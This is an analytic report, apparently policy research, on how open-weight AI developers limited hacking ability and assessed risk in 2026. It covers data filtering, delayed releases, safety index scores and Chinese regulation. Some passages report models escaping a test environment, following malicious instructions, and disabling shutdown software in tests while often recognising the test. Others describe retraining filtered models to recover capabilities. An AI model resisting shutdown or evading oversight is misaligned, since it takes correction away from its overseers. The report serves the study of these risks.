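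Altman's announcement had no end date, which makes it better evidence of a real check than Z.ai's. A company that names the release date before testing begins has probably assumed that the model will pass. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. Within hours of the launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gave 27 July as the release date for the weights. A week later the British and American institutes reported that K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and Moonshot still released the weights on the 27th. It may have judged the risk acceptable, but it has not said what result would have made it wait.

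### Models trained without hacking material

Moonshot did more with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot found that material about hacking had ended up in two parts of the model's training. One was the text used in mid-training, a phase between the initial training on general text and the final tuning. The other was the reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

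Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these measures. On xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. The Indian Express notes that nobody had independently verified the figures and that K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor. Publishing the comparison was useful because most developers who claim to have reduced a risk give no figure for what the model could do before. But the reduction is modest, since an attacker could still solve about nine problems with the filtered model for every ten with the other version.

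Moonshot AI released the weights on schedule. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the release to Wednesday 4 November, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* to the 5th, presumably because of the time difference. IT之家 also reproduces a table of scores that makes the filtering look less impressive. The Kimi K3 figures below come from Z.ai's model card, so the test conditions may differ.

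| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 54.4% | 74.7% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 8.1% | 15.0% | 20.7% | 42.4% |
| xdev-bench-hard | Not found | 57.1% | 81.0% | Not found |

On these figures, K3.1 Pro was more than twice as good at hacking as the model it replaced, even though Moonshot had trained it to reduce that ability. It was also well ahead of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed because it was worried about the model's abilities. In July the leading US closed models had scored about 76% on ExploitBench with their filters off. K3.1 Pro, which can be downloaded, roughly matched that score less than four months later.

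Moonshot arguably kept its promise not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", since Astra was far ahead. But that standard is very permissive, because a company whose models trail the best closed model can't break it. The best open-weight model matters more to an attacker who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, and K3.1 Pro seems to have outperformed earlier open-weight models on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. DeepSeek's December policy would at least require extra analysis and committee approval for such a release.

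Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it launched on 4 November. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company limited the cybersecurity material in training to "defensive" content and filtered out content on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards within days. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that Tencent released the main model's weights on 20 November. The wait for the smaller Hy4 Flash's weights was much shorter, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

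Tencent has no known before-and-after comparison like Moonshot's, so the size of the effect on Hy4 is unclear. The filtered categories also include skills that defenders need. Defenders use reverse engineering to work out what a piece of malware does, and they hire penetration testers to find weaknesses before criminals do. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July attack because closed models' safeguards got in the way of its investigation, and a model with less of this knowledge might have helped less.

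### How data filtering works

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, which refusal training leaves in place. Someone who downloads the weights of a filtered model then has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

In the main public experiment, described in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword search first picks out documents containing suspicious terms, and a small language model can then check those documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

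The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by training them on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By their measure, this was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after the main training.

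That is a strong result compared with refusals, but it does not mean that an attack would cost a lot of computing. By the usual approximation, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

A graphics card that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about nine hours. An attacker's main difficulty would be collecting hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text. A state laboratory could probably do this, but an amateur working alone probably could not, and a model's help would make the most difference to amateurs.

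O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filter can be bypassed without any training. Their models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had retrieved it. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find online. The gpt-oss result is consistent with this, since the retrained model had a web browser and beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats despite OpenAI's filtering. Gpt-oss is also many times larger than the models O'Brien and colleagues tested, and a more capable model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

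Closed developers have also studied filtering pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by 33%. The model lost little useful ability, but making a model attacker-proof would require a much larger reduction.

A newer experiment suggests that more precise filters would work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The filter's effect grew with model size. For the largest models, reaching a given level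 in medicine would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing with the filter as without it. These models were small by current standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

The large open-weight developers show little sign of filtering biology as effectively as *Deep Ignorance* did. Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 all scored above 85% on the biology part of WMDP, and a filter that effective should have brought their scores much closer to random guessing. When Tencent launched Hy4, it referred to the risks of both biological and cyber capabilities, but the filtered subjects it named were all about hacking.

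### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

The Chinese developers have publicly applied data filtering in an area where it probably works less well than it does for biological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon consists of specific facts and laboratory techniques in specialised literature. A filter can remove many of these documents while leaving other scientific material in the training data. A model trained without them can't easily deduce the missing details from general biology, and it can't run an experiment to check a guess.

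Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, understand how a program uses memory, guess what will break it, and try again when the attempt fails. Software companies want the same abilities for fixing bugs. A developer could remove every document containing the word "exploit" from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking by training it to be an excellent programmer. Because an exploit either runs or fails, the model can also make up for missing knowledge by trial and error.

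Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. Moonshot removed the cyber material but kept training the model on coding, and its hacking scores still rose. This is not a clean test of filtering, however, because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. According to IT之家, it built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, so the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. Filtering from the beginning, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have had a larger effect, but Moonshot would have had to train a new base model at far greater expense.

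The comparison also leaves out what happens after release. Someone could use public exercises to give K3.1 Pro the kind of practice that Moonshot withheld. Moonshot has not reported testing this, and the other version's 90.5% score suggests that some ability could easily be recovered. Xiaojian Li of the safety company Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg that removing such material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no existing method could eliminate the risk. That seems fair. For cyber skills, filtering makes the downloaded model somewhat less capable, so an attacker needs somewhat longer to prepare.

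### Weights that stay closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without open weights. Withholding the weights works better than any filter, but a company would also do this to protect its revenue. Ding and Anderson report the decision alongside the measures at Moonshot and Tencent, as part of a general reduction in offensive capabilities. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that Alibaba introduced upgraded security measures with the model.

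Neither report quotes Alibaba as saying that it withheld the weights for safety. In the press release, as quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), Alibaba's only comment on open weights is that smaller Qwen4 models will soon be available to developers. Alibaba also sells cloud computing and is expanding its data centres, so it earns more when customers have to use the model on its servers. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts the decision with earlier Qwen flagships, but some of those were closed too. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as services in 2025, long before their hacking skills were a concern.

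Commercial reasons are therefore enough to explain Alibaba's keeping Qwen4-Max closed, though safety and China's proposed export controls may also have contributed. A decision made for safety should come with a test result and some indication of what would change it. DeepSeek promises in its policy to give the reasons for each release decision, and Alibaba could have published its own reasons, even for a model it never intended to open.

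Meta's choices are similarly mixed. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as its models became more powerful. In October 2026, Meta gave both security and performance as reasons for opening Muse Spark but not Muse Wonder. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open suggests the company treated downloading as a separate risk. Meta had offered Muse Spark as a closed model since April, so if the open version is close to the original, this was a staged release of about six months. But by October Meta had a stronger model to sell, so giving away the older one cost it less.

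Neither Mistral nor NVIDIA is known to have attributed a delayed release or a closed model to safety concerns. They may never have found a safety reason to hold a model back, since a company whose models trail the best open ones will seldom have to consider doing so.

### What remains of vetted access after release

Closed developers limit dangerous capabilities differently, by offering the strongest version only to people they have checked. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its most capable models for security work. The company can then see what these users do and cut off anyone who abuses the model, and it can keep these restrictions in place indefinitely.

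Z.ai borrowed the approach for GLM-5.3 and planned to offer the model's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. Baptista and Chen noted that its announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for Mythos. But the programme could restrict access to those functions only until Z.ai released the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after that.

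Monitoring and the power to revoke access therefore end with release, but the benefit of a head start for defenders can last. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to vulnerabilities before opening GLM-5.3. Attackers can't use the released weights to find flaws that have already been fixed. Two weeks is a short time to fix them, however. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many users take longer still to install the update.

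Z.ai tried to keep some control through the licence. A company that sells access to GLM-5.3 and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must first pass a security review, and Z.ai decides the review's scope. This could lead the largest cloud providers to run filters and watch for abuse. The clause doesn't cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves, which are the obvious choices for an attacker. It also gives Z.ai some control over the companies most able to undercut its own hosted service. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro has a much lower threshold of $20 million a year, above which a company offering the model as a service needs an agreement with Moonshot. The purpose of that requirement looks plainly commercial.

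An open-weight developer could come closest to lasting vetted access by making two versions of a model, publishing the weaker one and offering the stronger one only to verified defenders on its own servers. Moonshot has already trained two such versions, since it compared K3.1 Pro with a version without the cyber restrictions, but there is no sign that it has offered the latter to anyone. This approach would give defenders a better tool than attackers have only if the published version were much worse at hacking, and a difference of 9.5 points is probably too small.

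## Do Western open-weight developers do more than Chinese ones?

Meta does more than the Chinese open-weight developers that outsiders have graded alongside it, and Mistral does less. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, the gap between Meta's and Mistral's scores is about twelve times the gap between the Western and Chinese averages. The index predates DeepSeek's safety policy and the delayed releases of that autumn, so the small regional gap may since have disappeared.

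### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from model cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, then gave letter grades. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain.

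The institute converts letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3). It averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains to get the overall score. It seems to round down when converting averages back to letters. For example, Z.ai's 0.88 appears as a D− (0.7) although it is closer to a D (1.0), so an F could mean anything from 0 to just under 0.7.

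| | Meta | Mistral | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.32 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | F | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D− | D | D | D− |

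The three leading closed developers scored 2.66 (Anthropic), 2.28 (OpenAI) and 2.01 (Google DeepMind). Meta is closer to Z.ai than to any of them.

### The averages by region

The Western average is (1.32 + 0.33) / 2 ≈ 0.83, and the Chinese average is (0.88 + 0.87 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.74. The difference is less than a third of the step between neighbouring grades. The two Western developers, Meta and Mistral, differ by 0.99, which is more than three of those steps.

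Averages of two or three companies depend heavily on each company's score, so it helps to compare the regional split with other groupings. There are ten ways to divide these five companies into a pair and a trio. Dividing them by region gives the smallest gap between the groups' average scores, so region is the least informative of these groupings. By comparison, pairing Meta with Alibaba gives a gap of 0.54, and pairing Mistral with DeepSeek gives 0.62.

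The result also depends on which companies count as open-weight developers. The institute assessed Meta on Muse Spark and Alibaba on Qwen 3.5 Max, but neither company had published those weights by June 2026. It assessed only DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on leading models that people could download. Among those three, the Chinese companies are ahead, averaging 0.68 to Mistral's 0.33. Counting OpenAI and Google as Western open-weight developers, because of gpt-oss and Gemma, would raise the Western average to 1.49, twice the Chinese one. But the institute assessed them mainly on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are closed, and the companies may not do as much for their open models.

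### Where Meta is ahead

Meta's lead comes mostly from work it has documented. For risk assessment, the experts could draw on Meta's safety report on Muse Spark, which includes tests on a version trained not to refuse requests. Outside testers such as Apollo Research and SecureBio finished their work before Meta deployed the model widely inside the company, while outside testing at OpenAI finished only after broad internal use.

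The Future of Life Institute found no published dangerous capability tests for the leading models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. Z.ai had published GLM-5's score for finding software vulnerabilities, but as a measure of skill, not as part of a risk assessment. The company also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

The index's detailed findings on safety frameworks list Mistral and the three Chinese companies as having no published framework, though its summary lists only the Chinese companies. All four received some credit for signing commitments, and the experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly more for having dedicated safety teams, so a D− in this domain does not indicate a partial framework. Meta has a full framework but received only a C−. The experts praised the framework's analysis of threat scenarios but found its treatment of chemical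 and biological risks inadequate, and they noted that Meta's board has no power over deployment decisions.

### Where the Chinese companies are ahead

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than both Western companies on current harms, which covers how models and products behave in practice. But the comparison with Meta is weak because the institute had no benchmark results for Muse Spark. The institute graded Meta on other evidence, including a $375 million penalty after a New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about safety and endangered children on its platforms. That case has little to do with how a company should publish a model.

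The comparison with Mistral is better, since the institute had results for both sides on four outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | Alibaba Qwen3.6 Max Preview | Mistral Large 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
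| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Center for AI Safety set (lower is better) | 60.2 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 69.3 | 34.8 |

Mistral is last on all four, but part of its deficit on HELM Safety looks like a measurement problem. That score averages five tests, including BBQ, which asks multiple-choice questions about social bias. Mistral's model got 14% of them right. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%, so the model probably often failed to answer in the expected form. Without BBQ, Mistral's average rises to just over 0.80 and Z.ai's falls to 0.77. Google's Gemini scored zero on BBQ, but its published average matches the average of the other four tests, so BBQ seems to have been left out for Gemini and not for Mistral.

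The AIR-Bench results are harder to dismiss. The benchmark consists of 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies, and the score is the share that a model refuses. Mistral's model refused 40%. GLM-5.1 refused 94%, but that figure probably makes it look better than it is, because it scored only 0.46 on a test that penalises refusing harmless requests. Alibaba's model refused 86% and scored 0.97 on that test. Alibaba's Max models are closed, so a filter may account for some of the refusals, but DeepSeek's open model also refused far more than Mistral's.

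These differences disappear on one of the most serious risks. The Center for AI Safety's set includes expert-level virology questions that specialists say a model should refuse. Z.ai's model failed to refuse 98.4% of them, Alibaba's 99.5%, and DeepSeek's and Mistral's 100%. Among closed models, Opus 4.7 failed to refuse 42.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Alibaba's model.

### What the scores leave out

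The index can't distinguish a company that doesn't test from one that tests but doesn't publish the results. DeepSeek reportedly ran internal tests for severe risks in 2025, and if it did the same for V4 without publishing anything, it would still get an F for risk assessment. This probably lowers the Chinese companies' grades more than Meta's, since Meta publishes long reports. The institute also has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its own sheets are sometimes inconsistent. In the summary, it credits Meta with paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk, but in the detailed sheet it describes Meta's programme as limited to privacy and security problems.

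Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and scored higher than Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so it can raise a score directly, and it also gives the experts more information to credit. But the effect can't be very large, because Alibaba finished only 0.01 behind Z.ai.

The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI policy, and companies score higher on its index if they share its positions. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another covers a company's stance on safety regulation. A company such as Mistral, whose leaders play down extreme risks, will lose marks for that view however carefully it tests its models. This lowers the companies' scores more than it changes their order.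 All five got an F for existential safety, so dropping that domain would barely alter their ranking, except perhaps between Z.ai and Alibaba.

The cut-off date matters more. If the experts gave DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 the same C− as Meta's framework, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by 0.17 to 0.28, depending on what number its F represents. The Chinese average would then rise by 0.06 to 0.09, which would close most or all of the regional gap of 0.085. The other companies have changed too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to work on its safeguards, Mistral released a safety classifier, and Meta assessed an open model that its framework didn't cover.

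The index does not cover NVIDIA, Moonshot or Tencent. NVIDIA's published framework would probably have raised the Western average. Moonshot and Tencent had no known framework in June, and they filtered hacking material out of training only later.

### Size, money and closed products

Company size explains the ranking poorly. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, but their scores are almost identical. xAI is well funded and keeps its leading models closed, yet it scored 0.65, below both.

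Whether a company's leading model is closed fits the scores better. Meta and Alibaba, whose leading models are closed, average 1.10, while the three companies with open leading models average 0.56. A plausible reason is that a company that runs its best model as a service has to deal with abuse itself and needs staff and tools for that. The index also counts open weights against a developer, because one indicator covers whether users can remove safeguards by fine-tuning. But that is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so if the experts weighted indicators equally, even the difference between an A and an F on it would move the overall score by only 4.0 / 54 ≈ 0.07. The bigger problem for the closed-model explanation is that nearly all of the difference in averages comes from Meta. Alibaba did no better than Z.ai, which publishes its leading models.

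Meta's record is more useful because its leading model went from open to closed while the company's nationality stayed the same. In the winter 2025 edition, when its leading models were still open, Meta got a D, the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. It ranked sixth of eight, behind at least one Chinese company. By July 2026 it had a closed leading model and a new framework, and it ranked fourth. Its grade had risen only to a D+, while Z.ai had fallen to a D− and DeepSeek to an F. Meta also had new leaders, whom the experts credited with taking extreme risks more seriously, and legal deadlines were approaching. Any of these could have contributed as much to its improvement as the move to a closed model. The grades also aren't perfectly comparable, because the institute added two indicators between the editions, on safety incidents and military use.

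### Comparisons with other methods

The clearest support from a different method covers only the Western companies. Özcan and colleagues reviewed policies in July 2025 without scoring them and also found Meta well ahead of Mistral. They cite a 2024 assessment by their own institute, which also found that some companies had robust protocols while others had no structured framework. SaferAI's ranking of published frameworks would be a less independent check, because the index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and draws on its evidence.

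Concordia AI's risk monitor, which tests models from both regions instead of grading documents, also found that which company made a model mattered more than whether the model was open. This supports the index's result only indirectly, because it compares models by openness rather than by region.

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a much harsher view of Chinese developers. It examines seven of them, including Moonshot and Tencent, and traces the most significant risks to China's political system. It also argues that China's AI rules are a tool of political control, not of safety in the Western sense. If Remler is right, the index may be too generous to the Chinese companies, since it attributes much of their rating to the regulatory environment. But he is asking what threat Chinese AI poses to the United States, which is a different question from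 whether Chinese developers test their models or publish the results.

He does report one figure that bears on company practice, which is that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as their US counterparts to follow malicious instructions. The index includes a separate benchmark of how well agents resist misuse and hidden instructions, on which lower scores are better. DeepSeek's model did badly there too, scoring 90.9 to Claude Opus 4.7's 44.5. Mistral's model also scored 90.9, and xAI's Grok scored 90.1.

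## Did the practices come from closed developers or from other pressures?

Closed developers supplied much of the vocabulary and many of the methods that open-weight developers now use. It is much less certain that their example led Chinese companies to start limiting their models' hacking ability in the second half of 2026, because outside tests, real attacks and pressure from Beijing all came within the same few months. These causes can also work together, since a company under pressure from a ministry may well copy methods a competitor has already developed.

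Promised deadlines, new laws and companies' existing rules explain most of the Western cases. In China, no known rule required Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3 or required Moonshot to filter its training data, so their reasons are harder to establish.

### Copied commitments and copied language

The AIIA's safety commitments share wording with the Seoul text, which is good evidence of copying but explains little of what happened later. DeepSeek signed the commitments, then released V3.2 a year later without reporting any safety tests. Transformer said that if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, this was extremely irresponsible. The delay of GLM-5.3 came twenty months after the pledge, so something more recent must have contributed to it.

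Z.ai's plan to reserve GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users is better evidence of influence from closed developers, because it passes most of the tests for transmission. No law required the plan, it came four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos in a similar way, and its announcement echoed Anthropic's language.

### Shared research and staff who move

Companies can adopt a practice from published research without inventing it themselves. By the end of 2025, anyone could read how OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, and how much filtering training data had reduced models' dangerous knowledge in experiments by Anthropic and others. Some of the shared tools came from outside the closed developers, such as the British government's Inspect software and Meta's Llama Guard.

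But a method being public is a weak explanation for when a company adopts it, because a company can know how to use the method and still not do so until it has another reason. OpenAI's worst-case test had been public for 16 months when DeepSeek published its policy, and the accounts of that policy mention no test on a retrained model.

Staff who move between developers carry knowledge that papers leave out. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work for OpenAI. Ding and Anderson quote him at an event in Hong Kong in November 2026, saying that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". OpenAI's framework is based on thresholds of this kind. Tencent had just removed material on offensive hacking from Hy4's training data.

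The quotation shows that a senior person at Tencent takes the risk seriously, but not that he proposed the filtering or learned to think this way at OpenAI. Moonshot also announced similar filtering 12 days before Tencent did, so one appointment at Tencent can't explain why both companies took it up.

### Refusals copied through distillation

A developer could acquire some of a closed model's safety behaviour without intending to. In the simplest form of distillation, it collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model to reproduce them, one token at a time. Training reduces

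loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the next token in the teacher's answer and *p* is the probability the student gives it. The formula treats a refusal like any other answer. If 2% of the collected answers are refusals, the student practises refusing in the teacher's words on 2% of its examples, unless the developer removes them first.

Users have claimed to see this in GLM-5.3. In a discussion titled "More refusals than 5.2" on the model's Hugging Face page, one user complains that the refusals are "exactly like Claude's" in language and reasoning, and wishes Z.ai had filtered them out. The comment is an anecdote without side-by-side examples, and models from different companies often refuse in similar phrases. Z.ai had also promised to strengthen the model's safeguards before release, which would explain more refusals without any copying.

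In a controlled study, researchers would give the same harmful and harmless prompts to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Claude and several other models, remove the models' names from the answers, and check whether judges matched GLM-5.3's refusals to Claude's more often than chance. Apertus would be a useful control because its training data is public. In a stronger experiment, researchers would train two copies of a small model on Claude's answers, one with the refusals and one without, and compare how the copies behave.

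Even a positive result would have limits, because distillation can copy the refusals trained into a closed model but not the separate classifiers around it. The student model has no access to how those classifiers reach a decision. GLM-5.2's uneven refusals in the government tests are consistent with this partial copying, but they are equally consistent with Z.ai having written its own refusal training.

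If an open model learned its refusals by copying a closed model, the practice would literally have come from a closed developer. But nobody at the open model's company would have assessed a risk or decided that the model should refuse, and the company could lose the behaviour in the next round of training as accidentally as it gained it.

### Customers and cloud platforms

Foreign customers probably have considerable influence over Chinese developers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that text models earn little inside China and that demand from abroad has become the main source of growth.

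These customers, however, worry mostly about where a model comes from and who can see their data, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities would address neither concern. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan of Z.ai, who said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". Lawfare reports that the annual US defence bill ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days, and that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese models, invoking the programme that had removed Huawei equipment from American networks.

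Cloud platforms could demand more of developers. Z.ai offers its models on Amazon's cloud, but the known safety condition comes from Z.ai, whose licence for GLM-5.3 requires the largest companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review.

Customers may still have influenced how Z.ai presented its caution. According to Axios, the company said that an open world needed an "open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and offered to let open-source maintainers use a GLM model to scan their code for flaws. It also publicised vulnerabilities found in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Citing the model's unusual hacking ability as the reason for a delay was also good advertising for a security product.

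### Outside tests and incidents

Test results are a more plausible explanation for Moonshot's behaviour than for Z.ai's. On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network. Ding and Anderson add that the model broke out of a testing environment run by the British institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Three months later Moonshot announced a successor trained with less hacking material. Three months was long enough to change the later stages of training, and hacking was the ability the institutes had warned about. Still, Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days after the warning, so any effect was on the next model.

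The public result for Z.ai was milder. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, four weeks before Z.ai announced its delay. The model got fairly good marks for resisting attacks, which gave Z.ai little reason to delay the next one. The jump in hacking ability that Z.ai itself measured in GLM-5.3 better explains the delay.

In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson). Later that month, Fangcun AI published 34 tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (summarised in The Straits Times). The model did better than earlier versions, but when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was instructed to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program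 to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

DeepSeek's policy, which covers loss of control, appeared five weeks later. But much of the work on it was probably under way by October, so these events more likely affected when DeepSeek published than what it wrote.

Closed developers also had incidents that summer, when models from Anthropic and OpenAI got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to face extraordinary dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release or require specific safeguards. If open-weight developers reason the same way, closed companies influence them through their accidents as well as their practices.

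### What Chinese rules cover

China's binding rules for AI models are mainly about content. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public generally has to file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes how the CAC reviewed models by asking them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping.

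24.KG, a Kyrgyz news site relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that under rules that took effect in November 2025, companies must check that at least 96% of their training material is "safe", and chatbots must refuse at least 95% of the test prompts likely to produce unwanted answers. Unsafe material includes subversion of state power, violence and discrimination. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft the rules.

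Chinese developers therefore already had to screen training data and train refusals, whatever closed American companies were doing. Moonshot and Tencent may have extended this work when they filtered hacking material. But the content rules alone would not have been enough. If the 4% allowance applied to tokens, a training set of 20 trillion tokens could contain 800 billion tokens of unsafe text. In the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, an attack used only 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

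Huawei's version of DeepSeek R1 shows what safety meant under these rules. Jackson reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University trained it to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. DeepSeek does not appear to have taken part. The model blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of threat but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts.

China has guidance on severe risks, but it is less binding. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, with a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and calls for a national system of safety assessment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety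 Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing to issue new binding law.

Chinese officials paid more attention to severe risks in 2026. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, notes that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" in his July speech in Shanghai, which was new. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September that the regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and on 23 September that TC260 had version 3.0 of its framework. Graylin and colleagues found in July that people close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as information control. Both accounts can be right, since a regulator can name a risk well before it checks whether companies have addressed it.

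Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile proposed controls on open weights themselves. Cheung and Wang describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. The scheme resembles the policy that DeepSeek published seven months later. IT之家 summarises that policy's release rules.

| Level | Chen's proposal for the state | DeepSeek's policy for itself |
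|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Basic technology goes through a filing process | Models below the best open-weight model can go out |
| Middle | Frontier technology faces export controls and a security assessment | Models at or above that level need a red-line analysis and explicit approval |
| Highest | Core security technology stays closed, or opens only within strict limits | Models at the global frontier stay closed unless DeepSeek can show a margin of safety |

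The resemblance is weak evidence, because Meta's framework also has three levels. If DeepSeek had such proposals in mind, it may have wanted to show that it could grade its own releases before the state did. DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues, so officials could convey their views to it without publishing a rule.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of which concern AI. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and would restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities.

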